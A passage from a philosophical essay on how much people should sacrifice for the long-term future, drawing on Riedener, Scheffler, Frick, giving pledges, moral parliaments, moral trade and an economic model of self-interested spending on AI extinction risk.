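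Riedener thinks that nobody can be required to let longtermist calculations govern their whole life, however many future people are at stake. If Kaya let them settle her career, her donations, her votes and even whether to break a promise, she would lose touch with almost everything she can appreciate or directly influence. This view avoids the trouble with fixed multipliers, but it works much like a cap on total sacrifice. Riedener accepts that a life can include considerable longtermist action without becoming alienated, and that we should spend far more on the long-run future than we do. A doctor who has so far lived for her family and her patients could give this year's 6,000 dollars to AI safety research without losing touch with them.

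Riedener's argument is even harder to apply to governments. Riedener begins with the United States choosing between helping Ukraine and investing in AI safety, and concludes that it should help the Ukrainians even if that is not best in the very long run. But a government does not have a life that could become inauthentic or meaningless. *Longtermism, authenticity, and where the burden should fall*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts Riedener's worries about individuals and proposes that institutions take on the heaviest longtermist duties. Those worries could still apply to officials and voters, but few of them would find their lives alienating because a fraction of the budget went to AI safety.

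### Extinction within decades

Suppose advanced AI would kill everyone in 2045. Most of the victims are alive now, and the doctor understands what they would lose. Their lives are not radically different from hers, and her daughter is one of them. Riedener's arguments give her no reason to care less about these deaths, and he counts anyone living in roughly the next couple of hundred years as a contemporary.

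That group is large enough to affect the comparison with bednets. Eight billion people are alive, and at ten billion births a century, another 20 billion will be born over the next 200 years. If a gift of 100 dollars lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, it saves an expected 0.028 lives among these 28 billion people, slightly more than the 0.025 that bednets save. On a person-affecting view, the figure falls back to 0.008. So even someone who ignored everybody born after those 200 years could rank AI safety work slightly ahead, though a small change in the estimates would reverse the order. AI safety work would lose its advantage of thousands or trillions to one, because that advantage comes almost entirely from people much further in the future. As Lloyd observes, this is true however soon the extinction would happen.

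Meaning still gives the doctor some reason to choose bednets. Riedener holds that a good result generally expresses more of the person who brought it about if she could have been certain of it than if it was highly unlikely. The doctor would probably save a child by spending her money on bednets, whereas giving it to AI safety research would almost certainly not prevent a catastrophe.

Both of his arguments apply fully to a slow decline that begins ten thousand years from now, since none of its victims are contemporaries even in his broad sense. If the doctor could act today to prevent it, she would be acting for people whose lives she cannot picture, and she would never learn whether it had worked.

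## Reasons to care about the future that start from one's own attachments

Sidgwick hoped for a life after death in which people would be compensated for their sacrifices. Samuel Scheffler, who proposed the prerogative described earlier, does not believe in one. In his two lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), he uses the word to mean the lives that other people will go on living after one's own death. He admits that this afterlife cannot compensate anybody or put injustices right, but he argues that we depend on it far more than we notice. If so, the doctor has reasons to protect the future that come from her own work, friendships and loves, and she can find them without taking up the point of view of the universe.

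### An asteroid and an infertile world

Suppose the doctor learns that she will live a normal lifespan, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after her death. Few people would be indifferent to this just because they would already be dead. Scheffler infers that we care about things other than our own experiences. Few people would weigh the joy the asteroid would end against the suffering it would end before reacting, so he thinks we also care about more than whether the best consequences come about.

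Scheffler thinks many activities would seem less worth doing if we knew that everyone else would die soon after us. Cancer researchers cheerfully work on cures they do not expect to live to see, so the prospect of their own deaths does not spoil the work for them. But a cure may be a long way off, and most of its value would lie in treating large numbers of people over many years, which could not happen if everyone died soon after the researchers did.

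The doctor may be horrified mostly because the asteroid would also kill her daughter. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, but no new generation will follow. James's characters sink into apathy and even lose interest in sex. Scheffler conjectures a milder effect, that people would lose confidence in the value of many activities and see less reason to pursue them.

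Scheffler points out that almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century, and that we don't regard this as a catastrophe. We would regard the infertile world as one, even though the same people would die at the same ages and the only difference would be that no one was born after them. He concludes that, in this respect, the existence of future people whom we will never know matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love.

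Self-interest could explain why people would see the end of humanity as a catastrophe, since the youngest would have nobody to look after them when they grew old. Scheffler finds it incredible that, if robots could care for them, they would be as calm about humanity's end as people now are about their own deaths. He acknowledges that this is a hunch about how people would react, and he claims to speak only for himself and anyone who shares it.

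Losing confidence in an activity does not prove that it has lost its value. Scheffler imagines a drug that would make people believe, falsely, that humanity had a future. We would not think the drug as good as a real future, which suggests we think the value of what we do depends on what will actually happen. He accepts that we could be wrong about this. He finds it implausible that cancer research would be just as valuable in the infertile world, but he is less sure that another article on John Rawls's political philosophy would lose value. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship would probably still matter a good deal.

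### Whether the last generation should despair

The lectures came out as a book in 2013, with replies by other philosophers. Susan Wolf asked how people ought to react to the end of humanity, which may differ from how they would react. According to *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she expected the news to be disorienting at first but saw no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it". They could still make beautiful things, learn and help one another.

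Wolf and Scheffler both discuss Alvy Singer, the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy would have a point if the end were due soon after his death. Wolf thinks Alvy should do his homework either way. Scheffler is not sure that we have any reason to treat the near and distant ends so differently, and suggests that we do not know how to think about billions of years.

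Harry Frankfurt replied that music and friendship do not need a future to be worth having, and that even searching for a cure could be worthwhile for the people doing it. He and Wolf also doubted that the thought experiments reveal much concern for others. As Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* explains, if the prospect of extinction would ruin the doctor's own life, she has a self-interested reason to hope it does not happen. Scheffler largely agrees, and says his argument shows more about our dependence on future people than about our altruism.

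He does describe one choice that tests our motives, between dying sooner and having humanity survive, or living longer as the only human being on Earth. He would choose to die sooner, but mainly because he thinks a life without other people would hardly be worth living. Niko Kolodny suggested a better test, in which humanity lasts exactly as long as you do if you choose the longer life. Someone who would still give up years of her life for humanity's survival cannot be trying to avoid loneliness, although she might be trying to avoid despair.

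The reviewer in Boston Review thinks Scheffler's comparison between strangers and loved ones is unfair, because we imagine the end of humanity vividly and our friends' deaths only as a distant fact. The reviewer proposes a fairer test, in which everyone you care about is in a prison that will be bombed in an hour. You can free them to live out their lives, but a device will then destroy humanity. Many people who accept Scheffler's conclusion in the abstract would surely find this choice hard. The reviewer adds that a necessary condition for a worthwhile life need not matter more than the life itself, or the Big Bang would matter more than our friends. Scheffler anticipated part of this objection by saying that humanity's future, unlike oxygen, also matters to us in its own right. That is a good answer to the charge that humanity's future matters only as a means, but it does not show that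 it matters more than the people we love.

The same reviewer raises a regress problem. Suppose people can lead valuable lives only if some later people do. Humanity will end eventually, so the last generation's lives will lack value, and therefore so will the previous generation's, and so on back to ours. The reviewer compares this to a Ponzi scheme, and avoids the regress by holding that joy in food, music and company needs no future to justify it.

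A partial dependence avoids the regress too. Suppose, for illustration, that half the value of a generation's lives stands on its own and the other half depends on how the next generation fares:

V(now) = 0.5 + 0.5 × V(next).

V is 1 if the future is endless, 0.5 for the last generation, 0.75 for the one before and 0.9995 for people living ten generations before the end. These values would explain why Alvy is silly but the despair in James's novel is not. They also limit what the argument can support, because the doctor's own life would gain almost nothing if humanity lasted a million years instead of a few centuries.

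### Interest, love, valuation and reciprocity

In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) developed these ideas into four kinds of reason for wanting the chain of generations to continue in conditions where people can flourish.

- **Interest:** much of what we do is more valuable if humanity long outlives us.
- **Love:** many people love humanity, and people who love something are distressed at the thought of its destruction.
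- **Valuation:** other things we value, such as singing, friendship and jokes, would disappear along with humanity.
- **Reciprocity:** future people depend on us for their existence and the state of the world, while we depend on them for the value of our activities.

Impartial beneficence starts from how good future lives would be for the people living them. Scheffler gives it some role, but his four reasons start from what people already value, so they don't grow in the same way with the number of future people. In a review of Scheffler's book, Greaves calculates that if 10^16 people are still to come, raising the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001 per cent is about as bad as killing a tenth of the population over the next century. Someone who cares about the future because they love humanity, or singing, doesn't have to accept that conclusion.

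Greaves doubts that the four reasons are a real alternative. She argues that love and valuation mostly describe how we already care, so someone who asks why we should worry about future generations will just ask why we should love humanity. The doctor could reply that she doesn't need a reason to love her daughter either. That is a fair reply, but it gives someone who doesn't love humanity no reason to worry about future generations.

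Reasons of interest face a dilemma. If they are self-interested, Greaves finds it somewhat grotesque to dwell on them when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler denies that they are self-interested, since we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that our reason to care then comes from love, valuation or ordinary beneficence. She seems right that such an interest is not an independent ground for concern, but it can still change how much someone sacrifices by helping. A mother who pays for her daughter's operation gives up money but gets something she badly wants. Similarly, a doctor who cares how humanity fares sacrifices less than an indifferent person would by making the same gift.

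Reciprocity is the least convincing of the four reasons. When two people exchange favors, each can stop if the other does. But future people cannot withhold anything from us, and they add value to our activities just by existing.

### Humanity as something worth preserving

Extinction would kill billions of people, but Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions will die anyway, many of them horribly and too young. The difference seems to be that, without extinction, other people will survive them. Some philosophers think this matters because it allows many more happy lives. Others think we should conserve humanity because it is a valuable thing that already exists.

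In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares these two answers and develops the second. On this view, humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and the appropriate response to that value is to sustain humanity. A museum curator who values a painting tries to keep it from decaying, but she does not conclude that she should fill as many buildings as possible with paintings. Similarly, someone could hold that creating happy people is not good in itself and still think it would be terrible if there were no more people. Without this value, the person-affecting view can object to extinction only because of the harm to existing people. Adding it supplies a further reason, but the value is not a matter of anyone's interests.

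The philosopher James Lenman has argued that since humanity will die out one day, it makes no difference from an impersonal point of view whether that happens sooner or later. But a painting will crumble one day too, and its curator still has a reason to mend the museum roof this year. The strength of that reason is less clear, since a painting that lasts 2,000 years is not obviously twice as good as one that lasts 1,000. Similarly, even if humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, that doesn't settle how many children's lives a slightly longer future for humanity is worth.

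It is also unclear what has to survive. *'Humanity'*, a paper on the meaning of the word, notes that Frick ends by raising this question without giving a positive answer. If humanity is a species, a few thousand people surviving in a bunker might be enough. If it also includes art, science and institutions, those people might have lost most of what was valuable. In that case, on some accounts, AI successors could preserve what was valuable.

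### Concern passed from parent to child

The doctor's concern could also extend to the distant future one generation at a time. She cares about her daughter, who may care just as much about her own children, and so on. If caring about her daughter includes wanting the people her daughter loves to do well, the doctor has an indirect stake in the lives of people she will never meet.

Suppose that each generation values its own welfare, W, plus a fraction a of everything its children value in the same way. Writing T for the total, and numbering the doctor's generation 0:

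T0 = W0 + a × T1 = W0 + aW1 + a²W2 + a³W3 + ...

Generation n therefore gets a weight of a^n.

| Value of a | Weight after 10 generations | Weight after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 13,781 |

At a = 0.8, if every generation is equally well off, all later generations together count for four times as much as the doctor's own. The first ten account for nearly nine-tenths of that, so extinction in 300 years would be a fairly small loss by this measure, though extinction now would be a huge one. The weight given to people a thousand generations from now is about 10^-97, so even a galaxy of 10^45 people would count for almost nothing.

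This depends heavily on a. Suppose that people also care directly about their grandchildren, and give everything the grandchildren value a weight of 0.2 on top of the 0.8 for their children. The weights then go 1, 0.8, 0.84, 0.832 and settle at about 0.83 for every later generation. Direct concern for grandchildren is ordinary, and adding it turns a concern that dies out within centuries into one that never does. The bottom row of the table shows that the formula can also overstate concern. Many parents would put a child's life before their own, but that does not commit them to valuing the hundredth generation almost 14,000 times as much as their own. Love for a child does not pass from one generation to the next as neatly as the formula assumes, and the errors multiply over thousands of generations.

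### Family trees that merge

Weighting people by genetic relatedness gives a different result. A child shares half of the doctor's genes, a grandchild a quarter, and a descendant n generations away (1/2)^n. If everyone in the line has two children, the 2^n descendants in that generation have a combined weight of 2^n × (1/2)^n = 1. The doctor therefore gives each generation of her descendants as much total weight as she gives herself, even though she cares less about each person in later generations.

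However, 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, so after roughly a thousand years she would have more descendants than people alive today. Long before that, her descendants would be having children with one another, so many lines of descent would lead to the same person. If each line counts separately, the total stays at 1 and spreads across most of the population. If each person counts only once, at (1/2)^n, then in a stable population of ten billion the total falls to at most about 0.001 after 43 generations.

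Someone born n generations from now has 2^n lines of ancestors leading back to our time. If every line counts and each carries a weight of (1/2)^n, the concern of everyone now alive for that person adds up to 1, which is as much as any of us gives ourselves. Together, living people would then have no reason to discount the future. But the doctor alone would count that person's whole generation of ten billion as only one life. A society could therefore have strong family reasons to pay for a precaution even if none of its members had much reason to pay for it alone.

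Genes are a poor measure of love, of course. An adopted daughter would get no weight at all.

### How many people, and for how long

All these are reasons to avoid extinction in the next century or two, which would cut off medical research and traditions, end the doctor's family line, and destroy humanity before it had gone through most of its possible history. They give much less guidance about how large the future should be. Cancer research is worth doing for a billion future patients, even if there could have been a trillion. Songs and jokes would survive in a population a tenth the size of ours. The enormous numbers in the strong longtermist argument come from space settlement and digital minds, and a person could have every attachment that Scheffler describes without wanting either.

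These reasons also give little support for concern about the year one million. Scheffler thinks we need humanity to survive for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after our deaths, but does not think our peace of mind requires it to be immortal. The reviewer in Boston Review notes that even horrible global warming might be acceptable from a purely self-regarding point of view if it came after the next few generations. Frick's reason extends further, because humanity could still be valuable in a million years, but the reason has no definite strength at any date.

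Concern for only the near future might still protect the distant future in stages. If each generation prevents extinction during the next two centuries, humanity survives indefinitely. Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial ones, which will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He also expects impartial reasons eventually to favour hastening the end, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. Even without that conflict, short-range concern protects only against dangers that are still avoidable when they are close. It would fail if something we did now caused an irreversible decline ten thousand years later, because by the time anyone was attached to the victims, it would be too late to prevent the decline.

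For a single donor, the reasons of interest are also very weak. On the figures used earlier, the doctor's 6,000 dollars would have about a 1 in 17 billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. Even if the whole value of her life depended on humanity's survival, the gift's expected benefit to her would be only about a 17-billionth of that value. She might do better to think of the gift as a way of taking part in something she cares about, as people do when they join a choir that would manage without them. That could justify giving something, but it would hardly require her to give the whole sum.

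### People without these attachments

Scheffler avoids making children central to his argument. He thinks people want a personal connection to the time after their deaths, so that the future seems like "a party one had to leave early" rather than a room full of strangers. Friends, students and younger colleagues can provide this connection, as can a nation or tradition that will outlast its current members. A childless surgeon who trains other surgeons may have a stronger connection to the future than a father who has lost touch with his sons.

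Some people have no such connection and do not miss it. In James's novel, those who escape the general despair lack imagination or are extremely egotistical, but a person need not be so extreme. One of the doctor's colleagues, for example, might live for sailing and enjoy it just as much in an infertile world. Scheffler distinguishes believing that something is valuable from valuing it, which also involves feeling and acting on its behalf. The colleague might sincerely believe that humanity is valuable and still be unmoved by the thought of its ending. Scheffler's reasons of interest and love would not apply to him, and Scheffler never claimed that everyone shared the attitudes behind them.

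If humanity has final value, Frick's reason applies to him, because that value does not depend on what he cares about. Impartial beneficence also applies to him. If he rejects both, the only lives he has reason to protect are his own and those of the people who sail with him, and he will care about preventing extinction only if it might happen while they are alive.

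## Dividing money and effort between one's own life and the future

Most people who care about both their own lives and the long-run future split their money and time between the two. The doctor still needs a reason to choose one split over another, and an economist would tell her to compare what the next dollar would do in each use.

### A budget with a fixed allowance

Suppose the doctor's welfare is the natural logarithm of c, the amount she spends on her own household in a year. Each doubling of her spending then adds the same amount of welfare, so going from 25,000 to 50,000 dollars does as much for her as going from 50,000 to 100,000. Suppose also that she values every dollar she gives away at a constant rate, k. A constant rate is reasonable for a single donor, whose gifts are too small to use up the good opportunities. If her income after tax is Y, she wants to maximise

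ln(c) + k × (Y − c).

One more dollar of spending adds 1/c to her welfare, while one more dollar given away adds k. She should therefore spend until 1/c falls to k, at c = 1/k. If k is 1/50,000, she keeps 50,000 of her 60,000 dollars and gives away 10,000. That is 4,000 more than she now has left over, so she would have to cut her living expenses. If she earned 500,000, she would still keep 50,000 and give away 450,000.

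How this principle divides her money depends mostly on the value she chooses for k. Suppose her gifts go to people who live on 500 dollars a year, and whose welfare is the same logarithmic function of spending as hers. A dollar adds 1/500 to the welfare of one of these people, 100 times what it adds to hers when she spends 50,000. By setting k at 1/50,000, she counts that person's welfare at a hundredth of her own, which is equivalent to setting the multiplier in Scheffler's prerogative at 100. If she counted the two of them equally, k would be 1/500 and she would keep 500 dollars a year.

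Her budget also depends heavily on what she believes about charities. Suppose she chose k for bednets and then accepted Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety. Even on their smallest estimate of the future population, AI safety work does 4,000 times as much good per dollar as bednets. If k rises in proportion, she should keep $12.50 a year. If the value of an extra dollar fell faster, with the square of her spending, she would keep about $790. Nobody can practise medicine on either sum, so an impartial doctor would keep enough to go on earning, but only because her earnings were useful to others.

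She can avoid this result by letting k represent how much of her life she is willing to give to impartial aims, whatever those aims are. The good that a dollar does would then affect where she gives but not how much. Many donors probably behave like this, though it is odd to give no more after learning that one's money could do thousands of times more good than one had thought.

### A tenth of income, or everything above a line

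Some people live on a fixed allowance. Under Giving What We Can's *The Further Pledge*, they choose a sum to live on, adjust it for inflation and give away everything they earn above it until they retire. The philosopher Toby Ord set his allowance at £20,000 a year and lowered it to £18,000 after the first year, according to the BBC's *Toby Ord*. His wife, a doctor, set hers at £25,000.

The reasonable costs of supporting children or elderly relatives come on top of the allowance. The doctor could therefore keep her 50,000 dollars and also pay for her daughter's upbringing before counting anything as surplus. The pledge limits what she spends on herself, but her spending on her daughter only has to be "reasonable", and parents disagree about whether that covers a selective school.

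Far more people promise a fixed share of their income. Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge* lists more than 11,000 people who have committed to giving at least a tenth to the organisations they think will use it best. The two rules affect rich and poor donors very differently.

| Income after tax | Gift with a 50,000-dollar allowance | Gift of a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 dollars | 0 | 4,000 |
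| 60,000 dollars | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| 500,000 dollars | 450,000 | 50,000 |

If everyone gave a tenth, people who earn less than about 55,600 dollars would give more than they would under the doctor's calculation, and people who earn more would give less. To get a fixed tenth from the same kind of calculation, the doctor would have to value her gift, g, by its logarithm too. If she maximised ln(c) + (1/9) × ln(g), she would give a tenth at every income. But raising her gift from 3,000 to 6,000 dollars would then be worth only as much as raising it from 3 to 6 dollars, although the larger increase buys a thousand times as many bednets.

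A tenth is easier to defend as a social norm. Giving What We Can's *Why is the 10% Pledge 10%?* calls it a good balance of "significant and achievable", mentions the Jewish and Christian tradition of tithing, and describes it as a minimum. A mild rule that many people follow can also raise more than a demanding one that few follow. If everyone involved earned 60,000 dollars, 11,000 people giving a tenth would raise 66 million dollars a year. A few dozen people at most have taken the Further Pledge, and at 10,000 dollars each they would raise a few hundred thousand. This doesn't show that a tenth is the right amount for the doctor. Someone who earns 500,000 dollars and gives a tenth still has 450,000 to live on, and it is hard to see how her life would suffer if she gave twice as much.

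### Separate goals

Julia Wise, who was then running Giving What We Can, argued against judging everything by its cost-effectiveness in *You have more than one goal, and that's fine*. She wants to improve the world, but also to enjoy her children, be a good wife and keep her friends. She sets aside Sunday morning for making pancakes and Monday morning for work. When she gives to a friend's fundraiser for a sick uncle, she uses the same budget as for coffee with friends, because the purpose is to support the friendship. She has a separate budget for doing as much good as possible, and she studies the evidence to decide how to spend it.

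Keeping the two pots separate means the doctor need not pretend that reading to her daughter is good for humanity, and she cannot count a gift to her old school as part of her effort to help the world. It also makes daily life easier. Wise recommends setting the donation budget once a year, after spending some time noticing how much other people need, and then treating holidays and lunches as everyone else does. She later added that she did not want people who give little to use the essay as an excuse, since she thinks significant resources should go towards improving the world.

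One reader asked how big each pot should be, and another thought the question had no stable answer. A goal such as preventing suffering is never complete, so a person who holds it always has a reason to move more money into that pot. She can justify the other pots only by showing that they help her to go on preventing suffering, and then they are no longer separate goals. This is a difficulty for someone who thinks that only impartial reasons count, but the doctor does not think so. She can answer that her daughter's claim on her never depended on its usefulness to strangers. That explains why there is a second pot, but not how big it should be.

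Time is harder to divide than money. The doctor can give $1,000 to AI safety research without learning anything about it, but a few hours a week of her own work on it might achieve nothing. To contribute through her work, she might have to change careers, which would take up most of her time, while a small monthly gift would leave that time free.

### Spreading resources across worldviews

The doctor might still want to split the money she sets aside for doing good, because she doubts her moral outlook. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, faced this problem with three worldviews. Under the first, it would judge grants by the odds of a good long-term future; under the second, by how much they helped people in the nearer term; and under the third, by how much they helped both people and animals in the nearer term. Its staff noticed that if they measured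 every grant in the same units, nearly all the money would go to a single worldview, so they chose to support several. The funder describes this policy as putting significant resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible.

One objection to dividing money among causes is that some of it must go to worse ones. An investor who knew which share would rise most would buy only that one, as Coefficient Giving concedes in setting out the case against diversifying. But nobody has that knowledge about worldviews. A funder with billions to give may also exhaust the best opportunities in one field, and can transform several fields at once. That reason doesn't apply to the doctor, whose 6,000 dollars will not exhaust the opportunities in any field.

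A reason based on fairness applies to her more directly. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* suggests that working on several causes reflects an agreement that supporters of different causes would have made before they knew which of them would become rich. Each might have promised to share in return for the same promise from the others. The doctor is not rich by local standards, but she has far more than a family at risk of malaria, and such an agreement would probably have given that family something.

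### A parliament of moral views

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a more precise way to share influence, called the moral parliament. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to the doctor's credence in it, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be right. The delegates bargain with one another and then vote on what she should do. A group with 51 per cent of the delegates could win every vote. To give smaller groups something to trade, all the delegates have to bargain as though a lottery would decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

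Suppose the doctor has a credence of 50 per cent in a common-sense morality that puts her daughter first, 30 per cent in an impartial view that counts only people now alive, and 20 per cent in strong longtermism. If she split 6,000 dollars a year in those proportions, the school would get 3,000, malaria 1,800 and AI safety 1,200. Half the fees may buy no school place, though, and AI safety research may be most useful early. If the fees do not start for five years, the delegates can do better:

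- AI safety gets the whole 6,000 dollars in each of the first two years;
- malaria gets it in the next three;
- the school gets it in the last five.

Over ten years, each view is allotted the same amount of money as before, but the daughter gets her place and the research is funded sooner.

The result depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, observes that when two people bargain, each can fall back on what they would have done anyway, but moral uncertainty has no such default. The default could be to split the money among the delegates in proportion to the credence in each one's view, or to hold a lottery and let the winning delegate spend it all. A delegate who wants something indivisible, such as a school place, may prefer the lottery.

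Without a parliament or something like it, the usual way to handle moral uncertainty is to multiply the stakes under each view by one's credence in that view. Vast stakes then outweigh everything else. On Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate, the doctor's $6,000 would save an expected 60 million lives through AI safety work and 1.5 through bednets. If she thought strong longtermism had only one chance in a million of being right, AI safety would still score 60 to bednets' 1.5, so she would follow longtermism despite being almost certain that it was false.

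In the parliament, a view's influence depends on the doctor's credence in it, not on how much would be at stake if it were true, so longtermism with one delegate in a million gets about half a cent a year. Longtermists can fairly object that this ignores relevant information. If longtermism is true, a huge number of lives are lost for each dollar the parliament sends to malaria, and a sensible way of deciding under uncertainty should consider how bad a mistake would be.

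One reply is that the stakes may not be comparable. As Ord notes, nobody has a clear method for comparing differences in value between moral theories, and on some theories there are no such quantities. A common-sense moralist who thinks the doctor would betray her daughter by giving the school money away doesn't measure that betrayal in lives. Another reply is that if the size of the stakes determined influence, supporters of any view could claim the whole budget by saying that even more was at stake. These are good reasons to limit the influence of vast stakes, but they don't show that a view's share of the money should exactly match the doctor's credence in it. If her credence in longtermism is 20 per cent, she could reasonably give it a third of the money because so much might be at stake.

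The limit is also less useful when the uncertainty is about facts. Two delegates who both give moral weight to everyone now alive might disagree about the chance that AI will kill them all, and the doctor should settle that by weighing the evidence, as she would for a diagnosis. The parliament represents moral views, so her wish for a holiday has no delegates and can influence the outcome only through views that permit her to take one.

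### Trade between people

The doctor finds it difficult to divide her money and effort on her own, but other people can do much of the dividing for her. Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria cares a great deal about animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other wants badly, and both think the world is better as a result.

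The parties need not both have moral motives. Victoria could pay someone to give up meat. Ord points out that charities already work in much the same way, because donors pay employees to do good that the employees would not otherwise have done. When the doctor gives to AI safety research, a researcher who cares only about the salary and the interesting problems can do the work that the doctor wants done for future generations.

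Ord's definition also covers people who hold the same partial morality but have different families. In Parfit's tuition example, the doctor and her colleague could agree to teach each other's children. One person can also gain from a kind of trade between their own concerns. Ord describes Alex, who longs to see Paris but worries about the carbon emissions from the flight. Flying and paying to offset twice the emissions serves both his own interests and his concern for the climate better than staying at home. But paying for the offsets and staying at home would be better still for the climate. A trade serves both concerns better than some starting point, here staying at home without buying offsets, and an impartial critic may reject that starting point.

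William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extend the idea to a very rich future in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). As people get richer, extra money tends to quickly matter less for their self-interested wants, but every further dollar can still advance their impartial aims. This is why the doctor earning 500,000 in the budget model gives away nine-tenths of her income. Different people can divide resources in the same way. Suppose most of humanity wants a pleasant version of ordinary life, and a minority wants as many happy lives as possible. If the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had all the other reachable galaxies, both would get almost everything they wanted.

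The bargain may work only if it is made before people know how rich they will be. Suppose a man who cares only about himself has an even chance of earning 20,000 or 2 million dollars a year, and his welfare is the logarithm of what he spends. He earns 1,010,000 on average, but his expected welfare is the same as if he were guaranteed 200,000. A longtermist fund could guarantee him 250,000 a year in return for whatever he earns. He would be better off, and if he went on working as hard, the fund would gain 760,000 a year on average. Once he knows that he is rich, he has no reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that people bargaining over the future might settle now for the things they want most urgently, but that once they are very rich and have those things, their remaining wants may be much harder to satisfy.

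The doctor can make this kind of bargain with herself. She earns 60,000 dollars now, so promising to give away anything she later earns above 150,000 costs her nothing today.

### Where bargains break down

The budget model does not describe rich people's behaviour well. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires hold about 16 trillion dollars, which would earn around 800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about 50 billion a year. That is roughly 6 per cent of the income, less than the 10 per cent that many people on ordinary salaries have pledged. Some self-interested wants may have no limit. A person could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect as many galaxies as possible.

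Wants that concern rank are a worse problem, because more resources cannot satisfy everyone who has them. If two rivals each want the larger collection of monuments, only one of them can have it. The doctor already faces a version of this. If she wants a place at the best school in the city, 50,000 dollars is enough only until other parents get rich enough to outbid her. An agreement to stop competing could help. Ord imagines two colleagues who plan to give 1,000 dollars each to opposite sides of a fight over gun control, but agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Parents who spend heavily on tutors to outdo one another's children could make a similar agreement, if enough of them joined.

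Some bargains make one side worse off than if the other party had never existed. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Alice does not care about animals but knows that Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he pays her. People with a wide scope of concern are more exposed to such threats than people who care only about themselves, because anyone's suffering can be used against them. If bad outcomes weigh more than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce, carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value that trade had created. Ord notes a milder version, in which someone might take up eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop.

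Trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria cannot watch Paul's every meal, but they could inspect each other's receipts, or each leave a deposit that they would lose by cheating. If the arrangement is meant to last for years, each also has a reason to keep it going. It is harder for Victoria to know whether Paul would have become a vegetarian anyway, and Paul may not know himself. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, but a contract can only control what Paul does, not show what he would have done without it.

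Strongly impartial people can also be less reliable partners in a deal. Ord observes that if nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it would not damage anyone's reputation, most forms of consequentialism (the view that the right act is the one with the best results) would require breaking it whenever that did more good. A longtermist who had promised the self-interested man 250,000 dollars a year might decide that the money would do more good if spent on the future. The self-interested man should therefore prefer to deal with someone who thinks promises bind even when breaking them would do more good.

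Trade works less well between two impartial aims than between an impartial aim and a modest selfish one. If one group wants to fill the galaxies with the happiest possible digital minds and another wants to fill them with flourishing biological people, neither has enough, and every galaxy one group gets is lost to the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some combined use of resources might satisfy both groups, but think this is unlikely when each wants something very specific.

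What people can gain from trade also depends on what they already own. Children at risk of malaria have almost nothing to offer a longtermist fund, and people who have not been born have nothing. Both groups depend on someone who already cares about them to bargain on their behalf, and what they get depends on how much that person has to offer.

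## What self-interest recommends spending on AI safety

People who care only about their own survival may also protect people not yet born when they pay to make AI safer. The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to estimate what such people should pay to prevent an AI disaster that would kill everyone. He assumes that someone will build advanced AI, so he does not consider how much risk its benefits would justify.

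### The price of a risk to one's own life

Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of its GDP as people cut back on work, travel and shopping to avoid it. Many experts think advanced AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade or two, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones gives this comparison only limited weight, because the pandemic was short and few people think 4 per cent was exactly the right amount. Chevalier (2025) also points out in *Existential AI risk* that people who stay at home during a pandemic mainly protect themselves, whereas a country that pays for AI safety protects everyone else as much as itself.

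His other starting point is the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. Economists infer it from people's choices about small risks. If workers want an extra 1,000 dollars a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, they value a life at 10 million dollars, roughly the figure American agencies use. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, which is more than America's annual GDP per head of about 85,000 dollars. Spread over the ten or twenty years before the risk becomes acute, that is 5 to 10 per cent of income a year, provided the money removes the whole risk.

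The doctor might not pay 100,000 dollars, since she earns 60,000 after tax. Someone who would pay 10 dollars to avoid a one in a million risk cannot always pay 100,000 to avoid a risk 10,000 times as large. But even 25,000 dollars would be more than most people have considered spending on AI safety.

### A model of a selfish society

Jones's model has a typical person who divides income y between consumption and safety spending, x. Everyone spends the same amount, and a single moment of danger comes at the end of the period. The person maximises

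u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where u is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after the spending, V is the value of the rest of the person's life and β is a discount for its being in the future. Nobody else's welfare appears in the formula.

In Jones's baseline case, the danger comes in ten years and the risk is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the typical person would want society to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP each year for the decade. He then changes one assumption at a time.

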